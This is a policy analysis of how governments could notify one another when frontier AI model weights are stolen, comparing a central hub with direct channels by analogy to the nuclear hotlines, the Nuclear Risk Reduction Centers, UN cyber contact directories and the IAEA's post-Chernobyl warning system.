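# Notifying Other Governments of Stolen AI Model Weights: Central Secretariat or Direct Channels

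## What a notice of stolen weights is for, and the routes it can take

When someone steals the weights of a frontier AI model, the government of the developer's home country may want to warn other governments. Governments already exchange warnings about nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks and military incidents. Some of these warnings pass through a central secretariat that relays them to every member state, and others go directly from one government to another. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the two routes for stolen weights, so most of the evidence on which would work better has to come by analogy from these older systems.

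A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. RAND, an American research organisation, treats them as the core of the model's capabilities. A thief who takes them gains what the developer paid for in data, algorithms and computing. Customers of a closed model use it through the company's servers without access to the weights, so the company can watch for misuse and close accounts. A person who holds the weights can run the model on private hardware, out of the company's sight. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, that the safeguards on models whose developers publish the weights are "effectively meaningless", since users can bypass them. Someone with a stolen copy can bypass them too.

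A weight breach is the theft or unauthorised copying of a model's weights. A notice is a message in which one government, the notifying state, tells others that a breach has happened.

### Why stolen weights differ from fallout or a virus

Unless whoever has the stolen copy publishes the model or uses it carelessly, a foreign government has no independent way to learn of the theft. Copying weights leaves the original in place and releases nothing that another country's instruments could detect. By contrast, a country can measure radiation from a damaged reactor upwind, or find a new virus in its own patients and sequence it. A notice may therefore be the only evidence of the theft that a government ever gets, and it must largely take the sender's word for it.

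The copying is also fast. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each (a round assumption, since developers of closed models rarely publish their size) takes up about 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A line that carries 10 gigabits a second moves it in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. Storing each parameter in two bytes doubles that to about 27 minutes. A careful thief would probably go slower to avoid setting off alarms. At 100 megabits a second, the same terabyte takes about 22 hours, which gives the developer some chance of noticing. That chance ends once the file has left the guarded data centre, and the thief can then copy it at full speed from several places at once.

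A government that receives the notice may have been involved in the theft. Unlike radiation or a virus, a thief can react to a warning. A thief who learns of the notice learns that the developer has found the breach, and perhaps how, and can move the copies or start using them sooner. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports a joint advisory by American agencies, dated September 8, 2026, on a related practice called distillation, the training of a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The agencies assessed that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation campaigns, and they called for information-sharing that would include "allied nations". No weights were taken in those campaigns, and the agencies' assessment is an allegation.

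Friendly states are not automatically safe recipients either. In October 2026, US federal agents arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. The case has not been tried, and nothing in that article shows that the Saudi government directed him. Still, Saudi Arabia is a US partner, and an American official deciding which governments to notify would now have to consider such cases.

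### What a notice can achieve

One use of a notice is takedown. If the thief has put a copy on a rented server or a file-sharing site abroad, the government there can ask the host to delete it or can seize the machine. It needs addresses, file sizes, and a fingerprint the host can use to recognise the file. The obvious fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, but changing a single weight changes the hash, so a thief can easily defeat it. Recognising an altered copy takes subtler tests of how the model behaves, which the developer may not want to share. Takedown can work while there are only a few copies in places that obey a court, but it is hopeless once thousands of people have downloaded the file or a state's own intelligence service holds it.

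Defence against misuse stays useful for longer. A government that knows a model with strong hacking skills has been stolen can tell its hospitals and power companies to patch faster and can watch for the kinds of attack the model is good at. To do this, it needs to know what the model can do but not how the thief got in, which is usually what the developer and its government most want to keep secret.

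A notice can also prevent a mistaken accusation. Suppose someone attacks a power grid with a stolen American model, and investigators recognise the model from its traces. Without a warning, the victim's government could easily conclude that Washington, or an American company acting for it, was behind the attack. An earlier notice would give it reason to doubt that. A rival is the state most likely to draw the wrong conclusion, so this benefit is lost if the notice goes only to friendly governments. But a government planning an attack with its own country's model could first announce that the model had been stolen. A rival would know this, and would probably want some proof of the theft before giving the notice much weight.

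Each use calls for different recipients and details. Takedown requires precise information for the few countries where copies are stored, defence requires a general description for almost every country, and avoiding a false accusation requires a believable message for the governments that trust the sender least. A two-part notice could serve all three uses, with a short alert sent widely and the sensitive details sent only to states that can act on them.

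### From the developer to a foreign capital

The developer's staff are normally the first to see signs of a breach. The information then has to reach the home government, which decides whether to tell anyone abroad. American state laws place only limited duties on developers to report to government. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. Weight theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

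The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered the theft of weights even without any injury, provided the theft was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended text, which the New York State Senate publishes, instead requires death or injury, as California's law does. New York kept a shorter deadline than California. The law firm analysis *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives it as 72 hours and says the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also sets a 72-hour deadline, or 24 hours where danger is imminent, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

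The injury condition matters more than the deadlines. If a thief copies the model and nobody is hurt for a year, the theft alone triggers no report under the California definition or the amended New York one. The company may well call the FBI anyway, but a legal duty that begins with the first casualty begins too late for a takedown. Even when a theft does count, the 10-gigabit line from the earlier example could send out 324 copies, one after another, before the 72-hour deadline.

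The EU's reporting duty is wider, but its deadline is vaguer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. It reports that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European AI Office, which supervises such models. The Act sets no fixed period, but providers that fail to report can be fined. The voluntary Code of Practice, which adds detail to the Act, gives signatories 5 days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and a theft of weights would ordinarily count as one. Elsewhere in its sample, the study found no binding duty in force on any provider to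 report serious AI incidents, and half the jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own.

These duties all apply to companies, which need only report to a public authority at home or, in Europe, to the AI Office. California's law lets the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and national security, but it does not list foreign governments as recipients.

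No law or treaty in force appears to specifically require one state to report weight theft to another. The 1986 convention on early notification expressly requires notice, but only of nuclear accidents. The nearest thing to a general rule comes from the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held that Albania should have warned shipping of a minefield in its waters. One can argue from this that a government must warn other states of any serious danger it knows about on its own territory. That argument is untested for stolen weights, whose danger depends on what an unknown holder later does with them. For now, governments send notices of stolen weights voluntarily.

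### Who relays the notice, and who receives it

Debates about notification tend to conflate two choices, one of which is who relays the notice. A hub is a central secretariat that receives notices and passes them on to member states, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear accidents. A direct channel connects two governments without an intermediary. Both routes need a focal point at each end, a national office named in advance that can send and receive notices at any hour.

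The other choice is whether to notify every state, a particular rival, or only allies. Allies can share notices among themselves with or without a hub of their own. A hub need not notify every state, and a government without one can still reach nearly every country through its embassies.

The United States did this in April 2026. The Straits Times' *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts*, a Reuters report, describes a cable that told American diplomats around the world to raise the distillation of American models with their foreign counterparts. Beijing got a separate demarche, which is a formal diplomatic message. The warning had a nearly universal audience and needed no secretariat. The subject was again distillation, and the cable was partly meant to prepare for later American outreach, so it was as much a campaign as a warning. It is still good evidence that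 a government can use this route.

The standard argument for a hub is that it needs fewer links. Connecting *n* states directly to one another takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, because each state needs *n* − 1 and each link serves two states. A hub needs one link per state, or *n* in total. Ten states need 45 direct links or 10 through a hub. The 193 members of the United Nations would need 18,528 direct links or 193 through a hub.

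That comparison overstates the hub's advantage for stolen weights. Almost any country can have an epidemic, but Schwab and colleagues note that the most capable general-purpose models come mostly from two jurisdictions, the United States and China. If only those two need to send notices, each must reach 191 other states, and they must reach each other, which makes 383 links. That is about twice the hub's 193, whereas the full network would be 96 times as large. The hub's advantage grows again if models of that class spread to more developers, or if two countries without developers need to talk to each other, for example because a copy has moved from a server in one to a server in the other. Someone also has to staff each link, and a small state may find it easier to staff one line to a secretariat than a separate line to each country with a frontier developer.

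### Four tests for a route

*Speed* is the time from the developer's discovery of the breach to the moment when a recipient can act on the notice. It includes the developer's report to its government, the clearance time (what the government takes to decide what it may say), the relay, and the recipient's reading and response. Replacing a direct line with a hub changes the relay time directly. Clearance time depends more on who will read the message, because officials take longer to clear a message for 192 governments than for one. Timestamps at each handover, from real notices or from drills, would show how long each step takes.

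*Trust* has to run both ways. The sender must believe that recipients will not misuse the notice, and recipients must believe that it is true. Trust could be measured by the share of breaches that later come to light that the home government had notified, and by the share of notices that recipients acted on. Both figures would rest on very few cases, and breaches that never come to light would not be counted. Exercises with an invented theft are probably a more practical measure. The reaction to American complaints about distillation suggests where trust would be low. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's version of those complaints "baseless allegations" in the same week as the cable.

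*Leakage* is the escape of sensitive details to people who should not have them, including the thief. It depends on how many holders there are and how well each keeps a secret. Suppose that each government holding a detail has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, independently of the others. With ten recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. With 192, it is about 85 per cent. Adding a hub as one more holder raises the ten-recipient figure by about one percentage point and barely changes the 192-recipient figure. On these assumptions, the risk depends almost entirely on the number of recipients. They understate the risk from a hub, though, because a secretariat that holds everyone's notices is a better target for spies than any single ministry. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft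 treaty, would require part of its central body to protect the state and commercial secrets that it learns. How well a secretariat meets such an obligation can only be measured afterwards, by counting who had access and how long the details stayed private.

*Inclusion* is whether the notice reaches the states that need it, including rivals. Two measures would be better than a count of recipients: the share of the world's large data centres in the countries a route reaches, since a stolen model needs somewhere to run, and whether the route reaches the government most likely to blame the notifying state for an attack. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from a China-based organisation with contributors from several continents, assessed 24 countries on public information up to August 31, 2026, and found fairly stable arrangements for cross-border notification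 of AI risks, case sharing and joint exercises in only seven. The indicator covers AI risks in general, so fewer countries could well be ready to handle a notice of stolen weights, although a government might also keep such an arrangement secret.

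## Direct lines between rival states, from the 1963 hotline to the UN cyber contact directory

The United States and the Soviet Union built direct lines between their governments to avoid starting a nuclear war by mistake. These lines are probably the best evidence on whether a government can warn a rival quickly and be believed. Some of the surviving messages are marked with clock times, so transmission time can be separated from the time a message spent inside a government.

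### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a letter from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington in full. A tougher message arrived before the White House had finished its reply. Eight months later, Charles Stelle of the United States and Semyon Tsarapkin of the Soviet Union signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) in Geneva, which created a hotline between Washington and Moscow. It opened that August.

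The 1963 hotline linked Washington and Moscow by teleprinter, over a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each side wrote in its own language and translated what it received. The two embassies delivered the encryption key tapes. The memorandum that set up the hotline also made each government responsible for delivering messages promptly to its own head of government, a step the other side could not guarantee.

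An American working paper of December 1962 had argued for keeping the hotline for emergencies, and the leaders did not use it for almost four years. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Six-Day War, the first substantive message came on June 5, 1967, the day the war began. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 20 messages by June 10. The United States used some of them to explain what its fleet was doing in the Mediterranean.

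American officials typed times on their file copies of the hotline messages. The U.S. State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* includes enough of these times to reconstruct three exchanges on the morning of June 10, when Kosygin was threatening military action unless Israel stopped fighting. The table splits the time between each Soviet message and the American reply into four steps.

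| Moscow began sending (Washington time) | On the line | Translation and delivery to Johnson | Agreeing a reply | From approval to sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:48 am | 4 min | 13 min | 25 min | 9 min |
| 9:44 am | 8 min | 13 min | 45 min | 8 min |
| 11:31 am | 3 min | 9 min | 11 min | 4 min |
| Total | 15 min | 35 min | 81 min | 21 min |

The hotline accounted for 15 of the 152 minutes. Johnson and his advisers spent more than half of the time deciding what to say. The file copies have no matching record of what happened in Moscow, but the Soviet message of 11:31 left 33 minutes after Washington's previous message, so the Soviet side was no slower than Washington.

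Most of the other replies whose times survive fit the same pattern. The first American one, Johnson's *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967), went out ten minutes after he approved it and took two minutes to arrive. A message he approved the following evening waited 38 minutes in Washington and took five to arrive. The one exception is a reply he approved that same morning, which waited 18 minutes to go out and took 22 to reach Moscow.

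The Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* reproduces a Soviet message of June 8 marked 9:48 am. An interpreter had translated it at sight by 10:28, Johnson had it at 10:31, and the official translation followed at 12:35 pm. The White House used the rough translation to save about two hours, which is reasonable when a message is short and its subject familiar. But a notice of stolen weights would contain terms that few diplomatic interpreters know.

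The two governments later added fax machines to the line under the *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1984), because fax was much faster than the teleprinter and could carry maps. By the 1967 figures, a faster machine would have shortened only the step that was already the shortest. For stolen weights, the same figures suggest that replacing a hub with a direct line would save little time, unless the hub were slow to pass messages on. Deciding beforehand what a notice may contain would save more.

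### The 1971 duty to report accidents

The hotline let the two leaders talk but did not oblige either of them to report anything. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) added a duty to report. Under Article 2, each side must immediately notify the other of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. The side that owns the weapon must also try to render it harmless or destroy it. Article 3 requires notice of unidentified objects on missile warning systems and signs of interference with those systems. Article 4 requires advance notice of missile launches that will cross the national border towards the other party. Urgent messages go over the hotline.

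This is a useful model for stolen weights because two hostile governments accepted a duty to tell each other when they had lost control of something dangerous. They limited the duty carefully, though, and a warhead that goes missing with no sign that anyone might detonate it does not clearly fall under Article 2. Article 5 covers other unexplained nuclear incidents, but it provides only that a government "may" inform the other. The injury condition in California's reporting law leaves a similar gap.

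The 1971 agreement has no inspectors and sets no deadline in hours. If a government kept quiet about an incident, the other side would learn of the violation only if it detected the incident itself. It could often detect missiles in flight by radar or satellite. An agreement on stolen weights that copied the 1971 text would depend far more on the sender's honesty.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

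In 1983 a working group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed that Washington and Moscow set up centres to watch around the clock for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. The group also wanted the centres to discuss nuclear doctrine. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes how negotiators narrowed the proposal. CIA reports from the talks record that the Soviet delegation insisted on limiting the centres to nuclear matters. As a former State Department under secretary for arms control, Gottemoeller has some stake in how well the American Center has worked, but the paper's traffic figures come from the Center's records.

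The U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet* (1987) put one Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in the State Department and the other in the Soviet Defense Ministry, and both opened on April 1, 1988. The Centers exchange the notifications that arms control treaties require, such as advance notice of a missile test. Either Center may also send other messages as a gesture of goodwill, and all messages are confidential unless both sides agree otherwise. Under the agreement, the Centers have no role in managing crises, and the hotline is left to the heads of government.

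The U.S. State Department's *NRRC Watch Center* describes how outgoing notifications are sent. The agency with something to report drafts the message in a format that the governments agreed on when they negotiated the treaty, with standard wording for each kind of information. Watch officers proofread the draft and check it against the treaty, and other staff review it again. The Center then sends it in English, within the time window set by the treaty or the drafting agency.

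The 1987 agreement relies mainly on the operators to acknowledge messages. Before a fax goes out, they can coordinate over an "orderwire", an encrypted text link between the two terminals, and a printer records what they exchange. The agreement does not require the receiving Center to confirm that it has understood a notification or passed it to anyone. An orderwire record can therefore prove that a message arrived at the Center, but not that anyone there passed it on.

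In a State Department transcript reposted by the blog Brandt's Random Government Press Releases, watch officer Jonathan Winward explained what happens when Russia announces a missile test. A communications officer receives the notification and hands it to a watch officer, who translates it and writes a cable. After the front office reviews the cable, the watch officer sends it to the National Military Command Center and other offices. If the matter is urgent, watch officers telephone the military and intelligence agencies before the written version is ready. A computer can translate some of the messages automatically because their formats are fixed.

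The American Center works in three eight-hour shifts, and the agreement with Moscow requires a watch officer qualified in Russian on every shift. The two Centers test the line every two hours with a person at each end. According to TIME, the American Center has two back-up sites, and its links to Russia run over satellites and undersea cables.

In its first year the American Center exchanged 1,800 messages with Moscow. Under New START, the treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, it received 5,223 notifications and sent 7,669 from 2017 to 2022, or about six a day in total. Gottemoeller and Zhukov accept that this traffic does not prove the Centers have made war less likely. It does give the staff constant practice, and each side is used to hearing from the other.

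The Centers can also send notices in no set format. On September 11, 2001, the attack on the Pentagon cut the usual military link to Moscow just as American forces were going on higher alert. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, sent a message through the Center saying that the alert was "not directed at Russia". The message explained something the Russians could observe, and it revealed almost nothing. A notice meant to prevent a mistaken accusation over a stolen model could be nearly as short, but it would be harder to believe than the 2001 message, because Moscow already knew about the attacks from television.

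Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the routine notifications as "in essence preauthorized". During the treaty talks, officials agreed on what to disclose, so nobody has to decide again each time. Governments could do the same for stolen weights by agreeing in advance on a short form, perhaps giving the date of the theft, the general class of the model and whether the developer thinks a copy has gone abroad. They would probably argue longest over how to describe what the model can do, but it would be quicker to settle that once, before a theft, than in the hours after one.

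### A notice that got lost in Moscow

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket, the Black Brant XII, from northern Norway. Russian radar crews did not expect it. President Boris Yeltsin put the strategic forces on high alert and, according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, spent several minutes with his commanders considering whether to activate the briefcases that control Russia's nuclear weapons.

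Norway's foreign ministry notified the embassies in Oslo on December 21, 1994, five weeks before the launch, naming the rocket and giving a launch window from January 15 to February 10. The critical delay was inside Russia, but accounts differ on where. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that the notification never reached the Defence Ministry, for reasons still unknown. In The Moscow Times' *Ministry Warned, Twice*, Yury Fokin of the Russian foreign ministry insisted that it had, on December 28 and again on December 30. Fokin was defending his own ministry, and the Defence Ministry would not comment. If he was right, the Defence Ministry had the notice for four weeks without it reaching the radar operators.

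Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the notice would have reached the right people if Norway had sent it through the Russian Center. That seems likely if the notice got stuck between the two ministries. It is less likely on Fokin's account, because the Center belongs to the Defence Ministry, which already had the notice. Even so, a round-the-clock desk that telephones urgent news to commanders would have had a better chance of reaching them than a letter in a file.

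The notice may also have looked too routine. The Nuclear Museum counts 607 Norwegian scientific launches between 1962 and this one. The Black Brant XII was much bigger than the earlier rockets, about the size of an American Trident II submarine missile, but the Norwegian letter did not mention this. An official who had seen many such letters could easily have filed it with the rest. The letter also told the embassies that no reply was necessary, so Norway had no way to learn that its warning had gone astray. Frequent messages keep a channel working, but they can also lead officials to overlook an important one. A notice of stolen weights should therefore state plainly how it differs from an ordinary cyber alert and ask for a reply from the office that will have to act on it.

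### A missile from India, March 2022

On March 9, 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, killing no one. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* describes it as the first time a cruise missile from one nuclear-armed state had landed in another.

India's defence minister told parliament that the accident happened during maintenance at around 7 pm and that officials "later learnt" where the missile had landed, according to Rediff (2022). Pakistan's air force had already picked it up on radar, first detecting it at 6:43 pm (7:13 pm in India), according to a military statement in Indian Defence Industries' *Accidental Firing of BrahMos* (2022). The missile flew faster than sound and came down within minutes, so a phone call could hardly have arrived first. An early call could still have told Pakistani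 commanders that it was an accident while they were deciding how to respond.

India publicly acknowledged the accident on March 11, 48 hours after the launch according to Kimball's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (2022). Sources disagree on whether India had told Pakistan anything privately before then. *The Missile Incident and Indian Misinformation*, from the Pakistani think tank CASS, disputes an article in which an unnamed Indian source claimed that it had. The source would not say when the message was sent or how senior the official who received it was, and Pakistani officials denied receiving one by any channel, including the military hotline. Dawn quotes Pakistan's national security adviser, Moeed Yusuf, as saying that India took two and a half days to explain itself, and did so only after Pakistan had publicly demanded it. South Asian Voices' *The Luck Factor* cites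 media reports that India never used the hotline between the two armies. The evidence favours Pakistan's version, though much of it comes from Pakistani sources.

The hotline was working, so a delay in transmission cannot explain the two days. Most of that time must have passed inside the Indian government, which had to find out where the missile had landed and then decide what to admit. The two countries' existing agreements did not help. A 2005 agreement requires 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests, but this was a cruise missile launched by accident. A 2007 agreement requires notice of accidents with nuclear weapons, but the missile carried no warhead. A 1991 agreement deals with airspace violations by military aircraft. In a separate article, CASS argued that India should have used the channels it already had.

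The theft of a model could fall between categories in the same way. An agreement that covered only the largest models would miss the theft of a smaller one built for hacking, and one that covered theft by outsiders might not cover theft by an employee who had permission to open the files. A safer agreement would include a general clause calling for notice of any loss of control that the other side might mistake for an attack.

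Yusuf warned against taking India's explanation at face value, and Pakistan asked for a joint investigation. India held its own inquiry and dismissed three air force officers that August. Pakistan would probably have been somewhat suspicious even if India had notified it promptly, but two days of silence gave it another reason to doubt the explanation.

### What Russia stopped sending in 2023

Russia suspended New START in February 2023 and made its return conditional on the United States ending its support for Ukraine. TIME reports that the American Center had until then received more than 1,000 messages a year from Russia, overwhelmingly under that treaty. Russia's daily updates on its nuclear forces stopped after March. The United States kept sending its own notifications until June, hoping Russia would resume. American officials expected the number of messages from Russia to fall to less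 than a tenth of its 2019 level. The treaty expired in February 2026.

Even so, both Centers kept their staff and went on exchanging test messages. Russia continued to announce its ballistic missile launches, as the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988) requires. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, confirmed that technicians still tested the channels, but he also told the newspaper Izvestia that conditions were "not conducive" to exchanging notifications.

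Moscow chose this silence, so neither transmission nor clearance explains it. A government that announces a missile test protects itself, because the other side might otherwise mistake the launch for an attack, whereas reporting where its bombers and launchers are mostly helps the other side and brings the sender little unless the other side does the same. This one case suggests that rivals are more likely to keep notifying each other of stolen weights through a bad period if the notices protect the sender from blame than if they require it to disclose weaknesses for the general good.

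### Cyber incidents on the nuclear line

In June 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for inquiries about cybersecurity incidents of national concern, partly because the Centers were already staffed around the clock. The agreement also connected the two countries' technical response teams and set up a telephone line between the White House cybersecurity coordinator and a senior official on Russia's Security Council. Technicians could therefore compare traces of an attack while political officials dealt with any accusation and the Centers handled formal messages.

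Neither side has used the cyber arrangement much. From 2017 to 2022, the Center counted only 26 messages under this arrangement and a separate European one combined, compared with almost 13,000 under New START. Arms control treaties require governments to report on a schedule, whereas cyber inquiries are voluntary. An inquiry also usually implies that the other side, or somebody on its territory, is responsible.

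The best-known message over this channel was sent by the United States on October 31, 2016, eight days before its presidential election. American officials later told reporters that it warned Moscow against interfering in the vote and invoked the international law that applies to armed conflict. The Democratic National Committee had disclosed the theft of its files in June, and US intelligence agencies blamed Russia publicly on October 7. Between those dates, American officials also spoke to their Russian counterparts directly. John Brennan, then CIA director, later testified that he had warned the head of Russia's security service by telephone on August 4, and President Obama raised the matter with Vladimir Putin in China in September.

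The formal message came more than four months after the theft became public, and the channel's speed had almost nothing to do with the delay. Obama's advisers had spent much of that time debating how certain the intelligence was, whether a public accusation would look partisan and whether Moscow might retaliate. Russia denied responsibility throughout, and stolen emails continued to appear until the election. Because Russia was both the recipient and the suspect, the message could work only as a threat. A government that suspects a foreign state of stealing a model from a developer in its country will face similar arguments about evidence.

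The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States and Russia, adopted its own cyber measures in December 2013. Each member may name a contact point for cyber incidents, and the OSCE secretariat periodically checks that the contacts respond. Members can also send formal messages over the OSCE's older communications network, which the American Center already used for military notifications. Gottemoeller and Zhukov report that the United States first used the cyber notification system in 2020, for the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers got into American government agencies through an update to commercial software. Washington later blamed Russian intelligence. If the notice went to all members, Russia received it too. Gamberini (2024), in *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*, still listed cyber incidents among the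 subjects the American Center handles.

China does not belong to the OSCE, so the OSCE's contact list is a poor route for notices about AI models. The UN has a list with a much wider reach, a global directory of contact points for cyber incidents that its Office for Disarmament Affairs opened in May 2024. Russia had promoted the idea, and a UN working group had approved it by consensus the year before. Joining is voluntary, and more than 100 governments had done so by mid-2025. Each can name a diplomatic contact, a technical one or both. The directory continues under the permanent UN forum that replaced the working group.

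The UN keeps the cyber contact directory, so a state needs to register only once. Governments then send messages directly to each other, and UN staff need never see the contents. A similar directory for stolen weights would avoid much of the leakage risk of a central secretariat while still reaching most of the governments a secretariat could. It would not help governments trust a notice, because no third party would vouch for it.

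The directory is also much less practised than the Centers. The UN office sends its contacts a test message about every six months, and a reply shows that somebody reads the mailbox, but not that the person can reach a minister on a Sunday night. A fault on the line between Washington and Moscow should be noticed within two hours, whereas an official could leave a post the day after a UN test and the gap might go unnoticed for half a year. A government can also deliberately leave a message unanswered. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

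A government could use either contact list today to report stolen weights, because copying files from a data centre without permission is a cyber incident whatever the files contain. The notice would probably reach a diplomat who covers cyber policy or an engineer on a national response team. The engineer could arrange a takedown, but other officials would have to judge what the stolen model could do and whom to warn, and neither list identifies them.

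## Chernobyl and the nuclear hub, 1986 to today

The direct lines between Washington and Moscow each linked two governments, but fallout from a reactor can reach dozens of countries. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986, Moscow announced nothing for almost three days. Five months later, governments adopted a treaty that made the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation in Vienna with close ties to the United Nations, the hub of a warning system. The system still operates, and its record is the best evidence of how a hub performs when a government has something embarrassing to report.

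### Sweden finds the fallout

The reactor exploded at 1:23 am Moscow time on Saturday, April 26. The fallout reached Sweden on Sunday, when radiation began to rise at some of the country's 25 permanent measuring stations, according to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986). Nobody looked at the readings until Monday, when staff came back to work and found the first ones, according to the American embassy in Stockholm, whose cables are in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Nuclear Accident* file.

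At about 7 that morning, a routine check at the Forsmark nuclear plant, on the coast north of Stockholm, found radioactivity on the soles of an engineer's shoes. The time is converted from a chronology by Laka, a Dutch archive on nuclear power, which gives it as 9 in Moscow time. The managers suspected their own reactors and looked for a leak. They shut the gates at about 9:30 and ordered an evacuation at 11. Around 800 people left, according to the Kyiv Post.

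The radiation institute in Stockholm heard from Forsmark at about 10 and had formed a task force by 10:30. The National Defence Research Institute, which ran a network of air filters for detecting nuclear tests, heard at 12:15 and immediately analysed the latest filter from Stockholm. The mix of radioactive elements on it could only have come from a reactor accident. The weather service's routine morning calculation showed that the air over Stockholm had come from the western Soviet Union. By about 1 pm the defence scientists had a list of five possible sites, including Chernobyl. Jensen and Lindhe write in *Monitoring the fallout* that suspicion first fell on Ignalina in Lithuania, which is much closer to Sweden. Six hours after the check on the shoes, Sweden knew what kind of accident had happened and roughly where, using only its own instruments.

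That afternoon, Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked Soviet officials what had happened. The officials said they had no information, according to the American cable. Time describes the Soviet response as six hours of denials. Christer Persson, who had supplied the wind calculations, was confident in them at first. He told the Kyiv Post that when Moscow did not confirm the accident, he began to wonder whether he had made a mistake and set off a political crisis. He doubted himself despite having good data, and a government that suspected the theft of a model from indirect signs would have much weaker evidence.

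At 4 pm Sweden's energy minister, Birgitta Dahl, told reporters that the radiation was not dangerous. She would not say where it came from, although contacts at her ministry told the American embassy that they were already certain it was Soviet. At 5:30 she called Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, and asked him to help find the site. He agreed to make enquiries.

A Soviet newsreader read a four-sentence statement at 9 pm in Moscow (7 pm in Sweden), almost 68 hours after the explosion and 12 hours after the check at Forsmark. The cable does not indicate that Blix's enquiry prompted the announcement. In the version that UPI (1986) quoted from the Soviet news agency Tass, officials named the plant and acknowledged that a reactor was damaged, but did not say when the accident happened or mention radiation.

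### How the news reached everyone else

The United States learned of the accident from Tass. According to the State Department's press guidance for the next day, Moscow had not made contact through diplomatic channels, although the two capitals had had a hotline for more than 22 years. On April 29 the American embassy in Moscow was still getting most of its information from Western radio. Its staff had not yet found a Soviet official who would discuss the accident, but the state committee for nuclear power safety had agreed to meet them the next day. The Swedish ambassador had asked a long list of technical questions and received no answers.

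An IAEA spokesman said the agency heard nothing from Moscow until April 29, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Cite Local Officials' Misjudgment* (1986). Andronik Petrosyants, the head of the Soviet atomic energy committee, insisted that the agency was notified immediately after he learned of the accident. Both accounts can be true only if Petrosyants learned of the accident three days after it happened.

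Finland's foreign ministry was on strike that week, and so were the people who ran the long-distance telephone service to the Soviet Union. Even if Moscow had sent a prompt notice, there might have been nobody at the ministry to receive it.

With little official information available, rumours spread. American diplomats passed on reports of 350, 2,000 and 3,000 deaths, which they said they could not check. Moscow acknowledged two deaths at that point, and the official count had reached 31 by September.

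Moscow broke its silence only when it needed help, and it used direct channels to do so. Soviet diplomats in Stockholm asked the Swedish nuclear inspectorate how to put out a reactor fire, but could give no details. The Swedes suggested asking the British, who had fought a reactor fire at Windscale in the 1950s. The Soviets made a similar request in West Germany, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thousands Flee Soviet Disaster*. A government that wanted a foreign host to delete a stolen model would have the same reason to make contact, unless it saw no hope of a takedown.

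### The 1986 convention

The IAEA adopted two treaties on September 26, 1986, one on accident warnings and the other on emergency aid. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reports that the United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed them immediately, after only four months' work. The negotiators could build on guidelines for reporting accidents that the IAEA had published in 1984, which the Soviet Union had helped draft but ignored after Chernobyl. When a reporter asked Blix whether the new treaty would have changed anything that April, he answered that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

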